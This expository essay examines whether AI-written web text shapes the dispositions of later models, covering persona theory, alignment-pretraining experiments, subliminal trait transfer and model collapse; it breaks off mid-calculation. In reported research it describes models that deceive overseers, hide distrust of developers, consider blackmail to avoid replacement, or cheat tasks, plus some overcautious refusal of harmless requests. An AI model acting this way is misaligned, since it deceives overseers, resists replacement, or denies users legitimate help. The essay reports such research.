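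The models shared a preference for model-written text in general and do not seem to have favored their own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the results and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. The best estimate was about 2 percentage points, with an uncertainty range that included zero. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports a similar preference for model-written text among models that judge summaries, even when a smaller model wrote the summary.

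"Antihuman" is a strong word for this, since the models may just prefer a certain style, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they wish anyone harm. But the preference could affect people much as hostility would. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models screening job applicants preferred résumés they had written themselves to equivalent ones written by people. An applicant who writes her own résumé could lose the job because of that preference.

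### How much of it is assistant prose?

Moltbook posts and chatbot conversations are unusual kinds of AI-written text. Much of the AI-written text that crawlers collect comes from businesses and sites that want search traffic. No study has measured how much of this text is assistant prose, but most of it probably is, because a business owner who asks a chatbot for a web page usually gets assistant prose by default.

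An AI-written page can be written entirely in the style of an AI assistant and express very little about people. It may address the reader as a customer and mention nobody else. Some sites can serve their purpose with almost no readers. The researchers He and Govindan found 32 nearly identical sites with machine-written posts on subjects such as jewelry and science. The sites carried no ads and apparently existed to link to other sites that were paying for a higher search ranking.

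Sites that are mostly machine-written also do less to keep their readers. Only 3.1% had links for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of other sites, and 2.3% used newsletter tools or similar services, compared with 7.1%. He and Govindan infer that these sites make their money from single visits. Publishers who don't expect readers to return have less reason to care whether their advice works. Other cases are more innocent, such as machine-written hobby blogs about bird care, gemstones and board-game rules that make no visible attempt to earn money.

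The effect of AI-written text on the web's mix of attitudes also depends on what it replaces. People already wrote cheerful sales copy before chatbots, so a plumber who switches from a copywriter to a chatbot barely changes the mix. Much of the open hostility in human writing is probably in comments and political arguments, which a chatbot's article about blocked drains doesn't replace.

### The arithmetic of dilution

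Suppose 2% of human-written documents are hostile to people, no AI-written documents are, and a quarter of all documents are AI-written. The hostile share of all documents then falls to 0.75 × 2%, or 1.5%.

| Collection | Human documents | AI-written documents | Hostile documents | Hostile share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human text only | 1,000,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 2.0% |
| Growing collection | 1,000,000 | 333,333 | 20,000 | 1.5% |
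| Training set of fixed size | 750,000 | 250,000 | 15,000 | 1.5% |

Adding AI-written text to a growing collection such as the web leaves all 20,000 hostile documents in place. But if a training set has a fixed size, AI-written text replaces human text, and the number of hostile documents falls by a quarter.

That reduction depends on AI-written text replacing a random sample of human text. If it mostly replaces sales copy, the effect is much smaller. Suppose only 0.2% of the 250,000 replaced human documents are hostile. The training set then loses 500 hostile documents instead of 5,000, and the hostile share falls only from 2% to 1.95%.

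The AI-written text may also contain hostility. If 0.5% of it is hostile, the overall hostile share in the original example falls to about 1.6% instead of 1.5%. If 2% of it is hostile, the overall share doesn't fall. The scams and manipulation on Moltbook suggest that how much AI-written text counts as hostile depends a lot on whether "hostile" means rude or harmful.

AI-written text that is cheerful but expresses no goodwill toward people dilutes both goodwill and hostility in the training set. Suppose that 4% of human documents express goodwill toward people in general and 2% express hostility. If a quarter of the training set is AI-written text that expresses neither, goodwill falls to 3% and hostility to 1.5%, so the ratio stays at two to one. If 4% of the AI-written documents expressed goodwill and none expressed hostility, the ratio would rise to about 2.7 to one.

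## What assistant text does to the models trained on it

A language model that can write a kind sentence can usually write a cruel one too, because its training text contains plenty of both. A model trained on a friendlier web might therefore write friendly text more often without treating people any better. The argument's fourth premise is that models pick up dispositions from the attitudes in their pretraining text, and the fifth is that those dispositions survive post-training. Both premises depend on how a program that predicts text comes to behave like a particular person.

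### A cast of characters

To predict the next line of a story, a model needs some representation of what the characters want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from one of Anthropic's base models, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. The paper calls the characters that a model can write in this way personas. It proposes that a model learns many personas in pretraining, drawn from real people, fiction and AI systems, and that post-training selects and refines one, called the Assistant.

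In *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) had already pointed out that when developers first asked models to write the lines of a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed, so the training text had no examples of one. The developers named a few traits, such as "helpful" and "harmless", and left the rest of the character undefined. Later models could fill it in from what people had written about earlier chatbots. Marks and colleagues also think that information about earlier chatbots influences the characters of current ones.

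Some strange results from fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, support the idea of a cast. Models fine-tuned to slip insecure code into their answers began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. This didn't happen when the examples included a request for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by asking what sort of character would write each answer. Someone who sabotages code without being asked is probably malicious, while someone who writes insecure code on request is following instructions.

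A plain statement can have a similar effect. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the claim that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

By the same reasoning, a model won't always learn kindness from friendly text. The gardener's reassurance to beginners suggests a kind writer when it appears on a page full of careful advice, but a writer who wants clicks when it appears on a site with an invented author and ads in every paragraph. A model that can tell the two pages apart could learn from the second that friendly phrases are a way to sell things.

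Models also learn which attitudes go with which kind of text. The mixing formula in the first section gives the friendly proportion of a whole training set, but a model predicts each page from its context. Suppose conversations with AI assistants are 1% of the text and 90% friendly, and cheerful sales copy raises the friendly share of everything else from 30% to 34%. A model that predicts both kinds of text accurately will still make the assistant friendly 90% of the time. The sales copy changes the assistant only if the model generalizes from the other text to assistant conversations.

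### Writing a character without sharing its aims

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting cruel pages accurately as much as kind ones. A convincing kind voice is therefore evidence that the model knows about kindness, but not that it wants to be kind, just as novelists can write convincing murderers without wanting to kill anybody.

The best reply is that a finished assistant acts only through its character. If the Assistant is kind, and nothing else decides what the system does, it makes little difference whether the underlying model "shares" the kindness. So the disagreement is about whether anything else decides. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views:

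- On the "operating system" view, the model only simulates, and all the goals belong to the characters.
- On the "router" view, post-training also creates a simple mechanism for choosing among characters, and that mechanism can pursue something no character wants, such as keeping users engaged.
- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as that suits them.

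They don't know which view is right, and their experiments don't settle it. In one, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose the Assistant's next task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words rather than the Assistant's. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed how the model predicts the user's text as well as the Assistant's, but this result is compatible with several of the views.

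According to one reply to *the void*, if the main danger is a character that behaves badly, it would help if training text gave models fewer reasons to expect AI characters to be malicious. That would do nothing about a language model that pursued its own aim, for example by turning the world into computers to predict its character better.

The character view may also become less accurate as developers do more reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for successful answers and actions. A commenter on *the persona selection model*, the forum version of the essay, points to a scenario in which a lot of this training distorts the original character instead of replacing it with another. Marks and colleagues accept that more post-training gives new kinds of goals more chances to form. In their experience, though, the character view didn't predict behavior any worse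 in 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year.

### Does post-training swamp the difference?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, replied to *the void* that writing about dangerous AI certainly affects a base model's expectations, but that post-training overwhelms them. His toy example has two possible characters, one good and one bad. If training worked like updating on evidence, then

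odds after post-training = odds before × P(training answers | good) / P(training answers | bad),

where the odds are those of the good character against the bad one, and P is the probability that each character would give the answers that post-training rewards.

Suppose the good character starts out four times as likely as the bad one, and many stories about evil AIs reduce that to even odds. This is a shift of two bits, since each bit doubles or halves the odds. If post-training then adds 20 bits in favor of the good character, the stories hardly matter, because the final odds are about one million to one instead of four million to one.

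Another commenter pointed out that many different characters would pass the training, including deceptive ones. If the bad character gives the same answers as the good one whenever a developer is checking, the ratio of probabilities is 1 and post-training leaves the odds unchanged, at four to one or at even, depending only on the pretraining text. A third commenter doubted that real training follows probability theory closely enough for such arguments, and thought that Hubinger's point would at best halve the worry.

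The same formula gives a reason to doubt that assistant prose teaches goodwill. A character that cares about people and one that is polite because politeness is its job would answer alike in ordinary conversations about recipes and spreadsheets, so post-training on those conversations would do little to distinguish them. Most assistant prose on the web is also text that either character would have written. A million more pages of it would leave the odds between them about the same, while text that shows somebody giving up something important to help another person would shift those odds.

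janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, thinks that the writing of earlier models influences later ones more than any particular discussion of AI does. janus's example is Sydney, the name that Microsoft's Bing chatbot used for itself in early 2023, when its strange and sometimes hostile conversations became famous. Suppose that later base models tend to slip into that role when they write as chatbots. A developer could penalize every mention of Sydney, but the model might then learn to hide the influence instead of losing it. janus would prefer to train the model to discuss Sydney openly and to treat itself as different. All of this is conjecture, but it is a way in which a few famous transcripts could matter more than millions of friendly sales pages.

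### Signs of chatbots in base models

If chatbot text influences pretraining, base models should show some sign of it. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of three models, Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1. On average the base models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Many of the refusals from the Qwen and Gemma base models read much like those of a chat model.

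The researchers also looked at how the Qwen and Gemma base models refuse. They recorded a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and took the difference between the averages as its "refusal direction". When they removed this direction from the base models' activity, the refusals almost disappeared. A direction taken from the chat version worked in the base version too, so post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that had already formed in pretraining.

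LLaMA 1's training data predate ChatGPT, but it still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a model doesn't need chatbot text to learn to refuse. Its refusals were short and blunt, and it often claimed not to understand the request or not to know how to help, whereas the chat version gave long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction also didn't stop the base model from refusing. Chatbot text might therefore have changed how later base models refuse, in both wording and mechanism.

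Other factors could explain the difference. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, leaving fewer examples of people complying with harmful requests. Qwen2's developers deliberately included text from earlier Qwen models and examples of instructions with answers, and Qwen 1.5 may have had similar data. LLaMA 1 is also older and less capable, and it is the only one of the three whose training data predates ChatGPT.

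A further test suggests that human text supplies much of the character. Pythia, an open model trained on text collected in 2020, refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt described an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", although many of these refusals also included claims of ignorance. Human assistants mostly don't help with crimes, and a model can predict that from human writing. Marks and colleagues cite related work on models' internal activity, which found that the Assistant is close to helpful, professional human characters and that the base models already had the same arrangement.

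Base models have also learned about particular chatbots. One experimenter asked the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 to continue a text that introduced a conversation between a human and Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5, none of which existed when the model's training data ended. The experimenter generated 50 continuations for each name. Many were incoherent, but others were recognizable chatbot conversations about pendulums, Windows settings or mathematics. Some of the imagined assistants claimed to be conscious or behaved like film villains. An imagined GPT-5, asked whether it liked humans, said it didn't really have an opinion. Others praised half-formed theories, and one wrote warmly about a user's vague plan for AI safety.

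This variety fits the idea of a cast of characters, and flattery seems to be as much a part of the chatbot role as helpfulness. But the experimenter didn't count how often each kind of conversation came up. The experimenter also used another model to rate whether the imagined assistants were well behaved, but discarded the ratings because some were badly wrong. Without a similar test of a base model from before ChatGPT, it is also hard to tell which traits came from chatbots' writing and which from stories about chatbots.

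Some finished assistants have even identified themselves as another company's product. When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users found that it often introduced itself as ChatGPT. The cause could have been ChatGPT transcripts in the web crawl or deliberate training on ChatGPT's answers. Either way, a name is easy to learn because it appears explicitly in the text, while goodwill rarely does.

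### Adding documents about well-behaved AIs

Controlled experiments can separate these influences, because researchers can hold the rest of the training text fixed. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of more selected material. The versions differed only in what they read about AI:

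- The unfiltered version had whatever the web contained.
- The filtered version lost about 9% of its web documents to a blocklist of terms about AI and sinister machines, and other web documents replaced them.
- Two more versions had the unfiltered text plus documents in which AIs face a difficult choice. In one set the AIs behave well, and in the other they behave badly. Each set made up about 1% of the training tokens.

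Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The added documents covered the scenarios in the first column of results below, but not those in the second.

| Training text about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
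| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40% to 6% is more impressive because the added documents didn't cover those scenarios. But random guessing would score 50%, so the unfiltered version did only slightly better than chance. The added documents may have taught a small model a clear answer to a kind of question it had previously answered almost at random.

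Post-training weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it. All four versions were trained to imitate the same 2.15 million example conversations, then trained on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered version chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the version with good examples did so 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the version trained on text about badly behaved AIs now chose better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

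These results are the strongest support for premises 4 and 5, but they concern news reports, lectures and stories that describe AIs. Ordinary assistant text is about everyday subjects such as drains, recipes and pruning. A page about drains may show how an AI writes, but it doesn't describe how an AI behaves when it could gain something by deceiving people.

The experiment also suggests that the style of AI writing had little to do with the effect. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and several open models wrote both sets of added documents. The documents about good AIs cut misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, while those about bad AIs raised them by 6. If style were what mattered, the two sets should have had similar effects.

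The unfiltered version's web text came from DCLM, which contains very little AI-written text, so that version learned about AI mostly from what people wrote. What people write about AIs may therefore matter more for the next generation of models than how politely AIs write about other subjects.

### A less encouraging test

The results depend a good deal on the test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers made three versions of a model after ordinary pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and skipped this step for the third. They then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems, with no safety training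 that might hide the differences.

On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the versions came out in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller and all three scored much better than the original models. In open-ended conversations, that order did not hold. The two versions with extra documents did about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the version without any. The version trained on documents about good AIs did better on a test of whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, but the version trained on documents about bad AIs did better than it on a test of concern for long-term human well-being.

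In task-based tests, some of which gave the model chances to cheat or secretly break rules, the three versions were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI's researchers suspect that any documents about AI misbehavior, good or bad, make the subject more prominent to a model and so help later training correct it. This would also fit Tice and colleagues' surprising result.

The researchers mention that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few, but that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tice and colleagues got most of their effect from the last tenth of training, which in their main runs contained about 500 million tokens of such documents. The larger model, the reasoning training and the more realistic tests are all more plausible explanations. The tests are the most worrying of these for premise 5, because a disposition that shows up only in multiple-choice answers wouldn't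 protect anybody.

### Rewriting the web on purpose

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) worked with text closer to assistant prose. They scored web pages for harmful content and had a model rewrite the harmful ones to explain the harm. One page was a bare caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The model turned it into a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynching was and why everyone deserves kindness. The new text expresses an attitude toward the victims that the caption lacked.

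They produced 100 billion tokens of such rewrites. They also used the worst pages to make dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request, explains why and suggests an alternative. Some dialogues replaced the user and the assistant with a student and a teacher, or with people who had ordinary names, so that the lesson wouldn't apply only to chatbots. Another model turned the dialogues into articles about ethics.

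Attacks that tried to make the finished 1.7-billion-parameter model produce harmful text succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. Its scores on standard tests of ability didn't fall, but it also refused some harmless requests. The experiment shows that changing the attitudes in web text can change what a model does, though a polite tone may not have been enough by itself, because Maini and colleagues also filtered the data, marked harmful passages with a special tag, and generated text with a method that steers away from the tag. Refusing harmful requests also doesn't show that a model cares about the people who would be harmed.

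Developers chose all the text in these experiments, and *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that a capable model could recognize the added documents as artificial, because nothing else in its training text refers to them. After post-training gives it a stable character, the model could make sense of its past through a familiar plot in which a child learns that its parents invented the world it grew up in, and rebels. The resulting assistant would distrust its developers and hide that distrust.

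One commenter replied that no evidence supports this, and that a 2025 study found that the reliability of a document's source made little difference to whether models absorbed its claims. The author answered that models in the same study learned claims less well when they contradicted basic facts about the world, and that the study used far less text than alignment pretraining does. Another commenter thought the model would have to recall the documents in detail, and would then have no reason to single them out from the synthetic data that developers use for other purposes. Several participants, including the author, agreed that developers could tell the model what the documents are for. The author also conceded that the evidence is weak.

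This objection applies less to assistant text that ends up in a web crawl, because nobody put it there to influence a model. But that text lacks the advantage of the planted documents, whose writers chose every scenario to show an AI behaving well.

### Traits hidden in numbers

So far, the traits have passed from text to model through what the text expresses. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that traits can also pass through text that has no apparent connection to them, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

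1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

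The student model often outputs "cats". A filter for hostile words could not catch a trait passed on this way, because the lists contain no words.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect for a student and a teacher that start from the same weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A simplified version goes as follows. Let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ, which produces the love of cats. On any input x, their outputs then differ by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) records how much each output responds to each weight. If a training step reduces the squared difference between the outputs, it changes the student's weights by

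student's change = η × Σ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ,

where η is the size of the step and the sum runs over the inputs. Multiplying by Δ measures how far the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

Δ · (student's change) = η × Σ |J(x)Δ|².

A sum of squares is never negative, so the student moves toward the teacher, or at worst neither toward nor away from it, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models start with different weights, the gap between their outputs is no longer J(x)Δ, and the guarantee no longer holds.

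In the cat experiment, an instruction changes the teacher's internal activity but not its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation for this case, in which the instruction acts roughly like a fixed direction added to the activity, and the student learns to add that direction itself. Such directions helped a model predict its own number lists more reliably than they helped a different model predict them, which would explain why the effect is strongest between copies of one model.

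### How fragile is the effect?

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. They found that transfer was strongest when the size of this addition, called its rank, was intermediate, and that it vanished when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on context. If they trained the student with an instruction that identified it as Qwen, a different instruction at test time usually weakened or removed the effect.

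*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) disputes the first of these findings. The researchers tuned the size of the training steps separately for each rank and found that the lowest ranks gave the strongest transfer. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student trained at the lowest possible rank named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Full training also passed on the preference when the researchers supplied far more lists, though repeating a small set of lists didn't work as well as adding new ones.

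This is relevant to pretraining, which adjusts all of a model's weights and uses an enormous amount of varied text. Full training therefore offers no reliable protection. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the relationship between the models does offer some. They used small base models with starting weights and training data that could be compared. For each pair of teacher and student, they counted the runs in which the student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favorite animal.

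| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The models in the first four rows are all versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters. Transfer between unrelated models happens more often than expected by chance, so a shared origin isn't necessary. The effect is usually tiny, but there were a few exceptions, with an increase of up to 61 points between two Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order.

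Part of the signal is just how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, and these still produced between 40% and 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and between 5% and 36% in OLMo. A preference for cats apparently makes some numbers slightly more common, and a closely related model can learn the preference from that alone.

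Useful skills can also transfer this way, through ordinary prose. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in words, then had it answer everyday instructions. A student from the same base model became better at counting letters after training on those answers, while a control student trained on the ordinary model's answers stayed at 26.6% accuracy.

### A web written by many models

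Unlike these lists of numbers, AI-written web pages come from many unrelated models. If AI-written text is 20% of a training set and ten model families each wrote a tenth of that text, each family accounts for 2% of the training set. The new model also usually starts from fresh random weights, so none of the models that wrote the web text is its teacher in the sense of the proof above. Quirks that differ between families, such as a preference for owls in one and eagles in another, would also partly cancel out.

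Hidden signals in crawled text are therefore unlikely to pass on much kindness or hostility. They could still pass on traits that many models share, because those don't cancel out. But a shared habit such as flattery is visible in the text, so a new model can learn it by predicting text that contains it, without any hidden signal.

Preferences seem to pass between unrelated models mainly through visible traces in the text, even when researchers try to remove those traces. In an experiment that Feng and colleagues describe, a teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary instructions. Software and a language model then removed every answer that seemed to hint at the preference. Students from other model families still picked it up when trained on the remaining answers. Later work found that subtle traces had survived the filter, and that people and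 models could often identify the preference by reading the answers. A model's attitudes toward people could leave similar traces in pages about drains or pruning, for instance in whom it blames when something goes wrong. This is one of the few ways ordinary assistant prose might pass on a real attitude, and it would work as well for contempt as for goodwill.

Hidden transmission is a more serious possibility when a developer uses its own assistant to write synthetic data and then continues training the same base model on that text. The teacher and student are then closely related, one model may write billions of tokens, and the text often comes late in training, as it did in Olmo 3's midtraining. Filtering out hostile or deceptive sentences would remove only the visible signs of a disposition. The assistant's dispositions, good or bad, could still reach its successor through pages that never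 mention people. Even a small transfer might add up over several generations.

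## What model collapse is and when it happens

Small errors can build up over generations of models, just as hidden traits might. A model that learns from an earlier model's output can pick up its mistakes and add new ones. Researchers have called the resulting damage model collapse since 2023. They disagree about what kind of damage counts, which explains much of the dispute about whether collapse threatens future models.

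### Several kinds of damage under one name

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Many of the papers never defined it, and some used several definitions. The definitions mostly describe four kinds of damage.

| Kind of damage | What it could look like in a model that answers gardening questions |
| --- | --- |
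| Loss of rare cases | It still knows how to prune apple trees but has forgotten medlars |
| Shrinking variety | Its answers about apple trees all become nearly the same |
| Rising error | Each generation predicts human gardening pages less well than the one before |
| Slower gains from more data | Doubling the training text helps less than it would if people had written all of it |

Three of the eight definitions are about rising error, because researchers disagree about whether collapse means any rise, a catastrophic rise, or a rise that never stops. The table leaves out two definitions, one for models that blur distinct kinds of content together and one for models that produce things with no basis in the original data.

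Researchers define model collapse differently, which has led them to opposite conclusions from the same graph. In an experiment on generated faces, a measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but another team said the models had avoided collapse, since the error had stopped rising.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

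The simplest example of collapse needs no language model. Suppose the heights of apple trees follow a bell curve.

1. Measure 100 trees.
2. Fit a bell curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those 100 heights most probable. Its center is their average, and its variance is their average squared distance from that center.
3. Draw 100 made-up heights from the fitted curve and discard the real ones.
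4. Fit a new curve to the made-up heights, and repeat.

The fitted curve is slightly too narrow on average, because the center in step 2 comes from the samples themselves and so lies closer to them than the true center does. For n samples,

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance.

With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 0.99 each round, so it is about 90% of the original after 10 rounds and 37% after 100. Unusual heights disappear much faster. At the start, about one tree in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the average height. On a curve with the same center and 37% of the variance, about one in 1.4 million is that far from the average.

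Dividing by n − 1 instead of n in step 2 corrects the bias. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in any actual run still shrinks to zero with probability one. The average stays constant because a few runs with enormous variance offset nearly all the others, which narrow. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that averages over many runs are therefore a poor guide for developers, who go through the sequence of models only once. Even in the uncorrected example, the average variance after 100 rounds is 37% of its original value, but the median is only about 13%.

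Variance shrinks much more slowly when the sample is larger. With a million trees per round, 100 rounds would remove about 0.01% of the expected variance. Fresh data also limits the loss. If 10 of the 100 heights in each round came from real trees, the expected variance would settle at about 95% of the original instead of falling toward zero.

### Where the errors come from

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes three sources of error, one of which is sampling.

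- Statistical error comes from having a limited number of samples. If one page in 10,000 mentions medlars, a sample of 10,000 pages has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained on that sample can't pass on what it never saw.
- Expressivity error comes from a model that is too simple for the data. A single bell curve fitted to a mixture of dwarf and full-sized trees will predict plenty of medium-sized ones that don't exist. More data wouldn't help.
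- Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may favor certain solutions even with unlimited data and a large enough model.

A more flexible model reduces expressivity error, but it can also copy the accidents of its sample more faithfully and pass those on.

For data that falls into separate categories, such as kinds of tree, Shumailov and colleagues prove that repeated sampling ends with a single category if nothing restores the lost ones. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the number of rounds this takes grows with the amount of data. If the proof applied directly to the web's roughly one quadrillion tokens of text, developers could train trillions of models before complete collapse. But a kind of tree that appears about once in the data can vanish in the first round, however large the dataset is.

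### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also tested language models by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small model that Meta had pretrained, on Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on these real articles cut the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They repeated the process for several generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

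The paper reports a loss "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" when no original text was used after the first generation. This probably means that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, though the paper doesn't explain how that fits with the earlier figure of 34. Performance fell only slightly when a random 10% of the original text was mixed in at every generation.

Later models wrote more passages that the first model would have been very likely to produce, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled facts about church architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Repetition wasn't the underlying cause, because penalizing repeated phrases made the later models worse.

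The experiment was quite unlike the web, although its result became famous as a warning about the web. Each model was trained mostly or entirely on text from its immediate predecessor, and nobody added new human text. The models also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards variety by design. Schaeffer and colleagues add that in the 2023 version of the paper, perplexity eventually levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. That plateau doesn't meet several of the eight definitions of collapse.

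### Keeping the old data

New web pages don't usually replace old ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what difference this makes in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by comparing two ways of training a series of models. Under "replace", each model trains only on the previous model's output. Under "accumulate", each model trains on the original data and the output of all earlier models.

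They worked out the mathematics for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model estimates the weights from T real examples whose answers contain random noise. It then produces new answers for the same T inputs, with fresh noise added, and the next model learns from those.

Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the errors that the noise in each batch would cause on its own. Under "replace", they add up, so the third model is off by e₁ + e₂ + e₃. Under "accumulate", the second model learns from two equal batches. One is off by e₁ and the other by e₁ + e₂, so the model is off by their average, e₁ + e₂/2. With a third batch, the third model is off by e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3. Each new error has less effect because each new batch is a smaller share of the data.

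The errors are independent, so their expected squares add. After n rounds,

error under "replace" = E × n,

error under "accumulate" = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

where E is the expected squared error of the first model. The upper sum grows forever, while the lower one never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a variant in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output but gets as much of it as "accumulate" would provide. The error then grows slowly, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

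| Rounds | Replace | Replace, with growing datasets | Accumulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 1.64 |

The numbers are multiples of E. The growing datasets still fail in the long run, so adding data isn't enough; the original examples have to stay in the mix. In this scheme the model trains on all the data without labels, so developers only have to keep the old data. This answers the objection from Myakala and colleagues that accumulation requires developers to tell real data from synthetic.

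Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained small language models from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each generation of models wrote a new collection of the same size. The table shows each model's loss on the original kind of story, where lower is better.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace | Tenth, replace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
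| The same, with more predictable sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not tested |

The damage under "replace" was far worse when the models generated more predictable text. This supports the suspicion that beam search made the damage in the Wikipedia experiment look worse than it would have with ordinary sampling.

The small improvements under "accumulate" might have come from training longer on similar text, rather than from anything specific to synthetic stories, because the larger datasets also meant more training steps. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment didn't measure whether models lose anything that people write and chatbots don't.

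A separate test on photographs of faces gives more reason for concern about rare cases. With accumulated data, the image models got worse only slowly, and their output still varied in major ways, such as gender. But they seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories, even though they could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them. A measure of average error could easily miss this kind of loss.

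### An error that more data doesn't remove

Six months later, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Strong Model Collapse* that mixing real and synthetic data doesn't solve the problem. They studied what happens within a single generation when the amount of training data grows but a fixed share of it is synthetic.

Their main result is also about linear regression. Real examples follow one rule for turning inputs into answers, and synthetic examples follow a slightly different one. In the simplest case, with many more examples than weights to learn,

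test error ≈ σ² × d/n + p² × c²,

where σ² is the noise in the answers, d is the number of weights, n is the number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic rule departs from the real one. More data shrinks the σ² term but does nothing to the other, so the error approaches a floor of p²c².

Suppose that σ² and c² are both 1 and that the model has 100 weights to learn.

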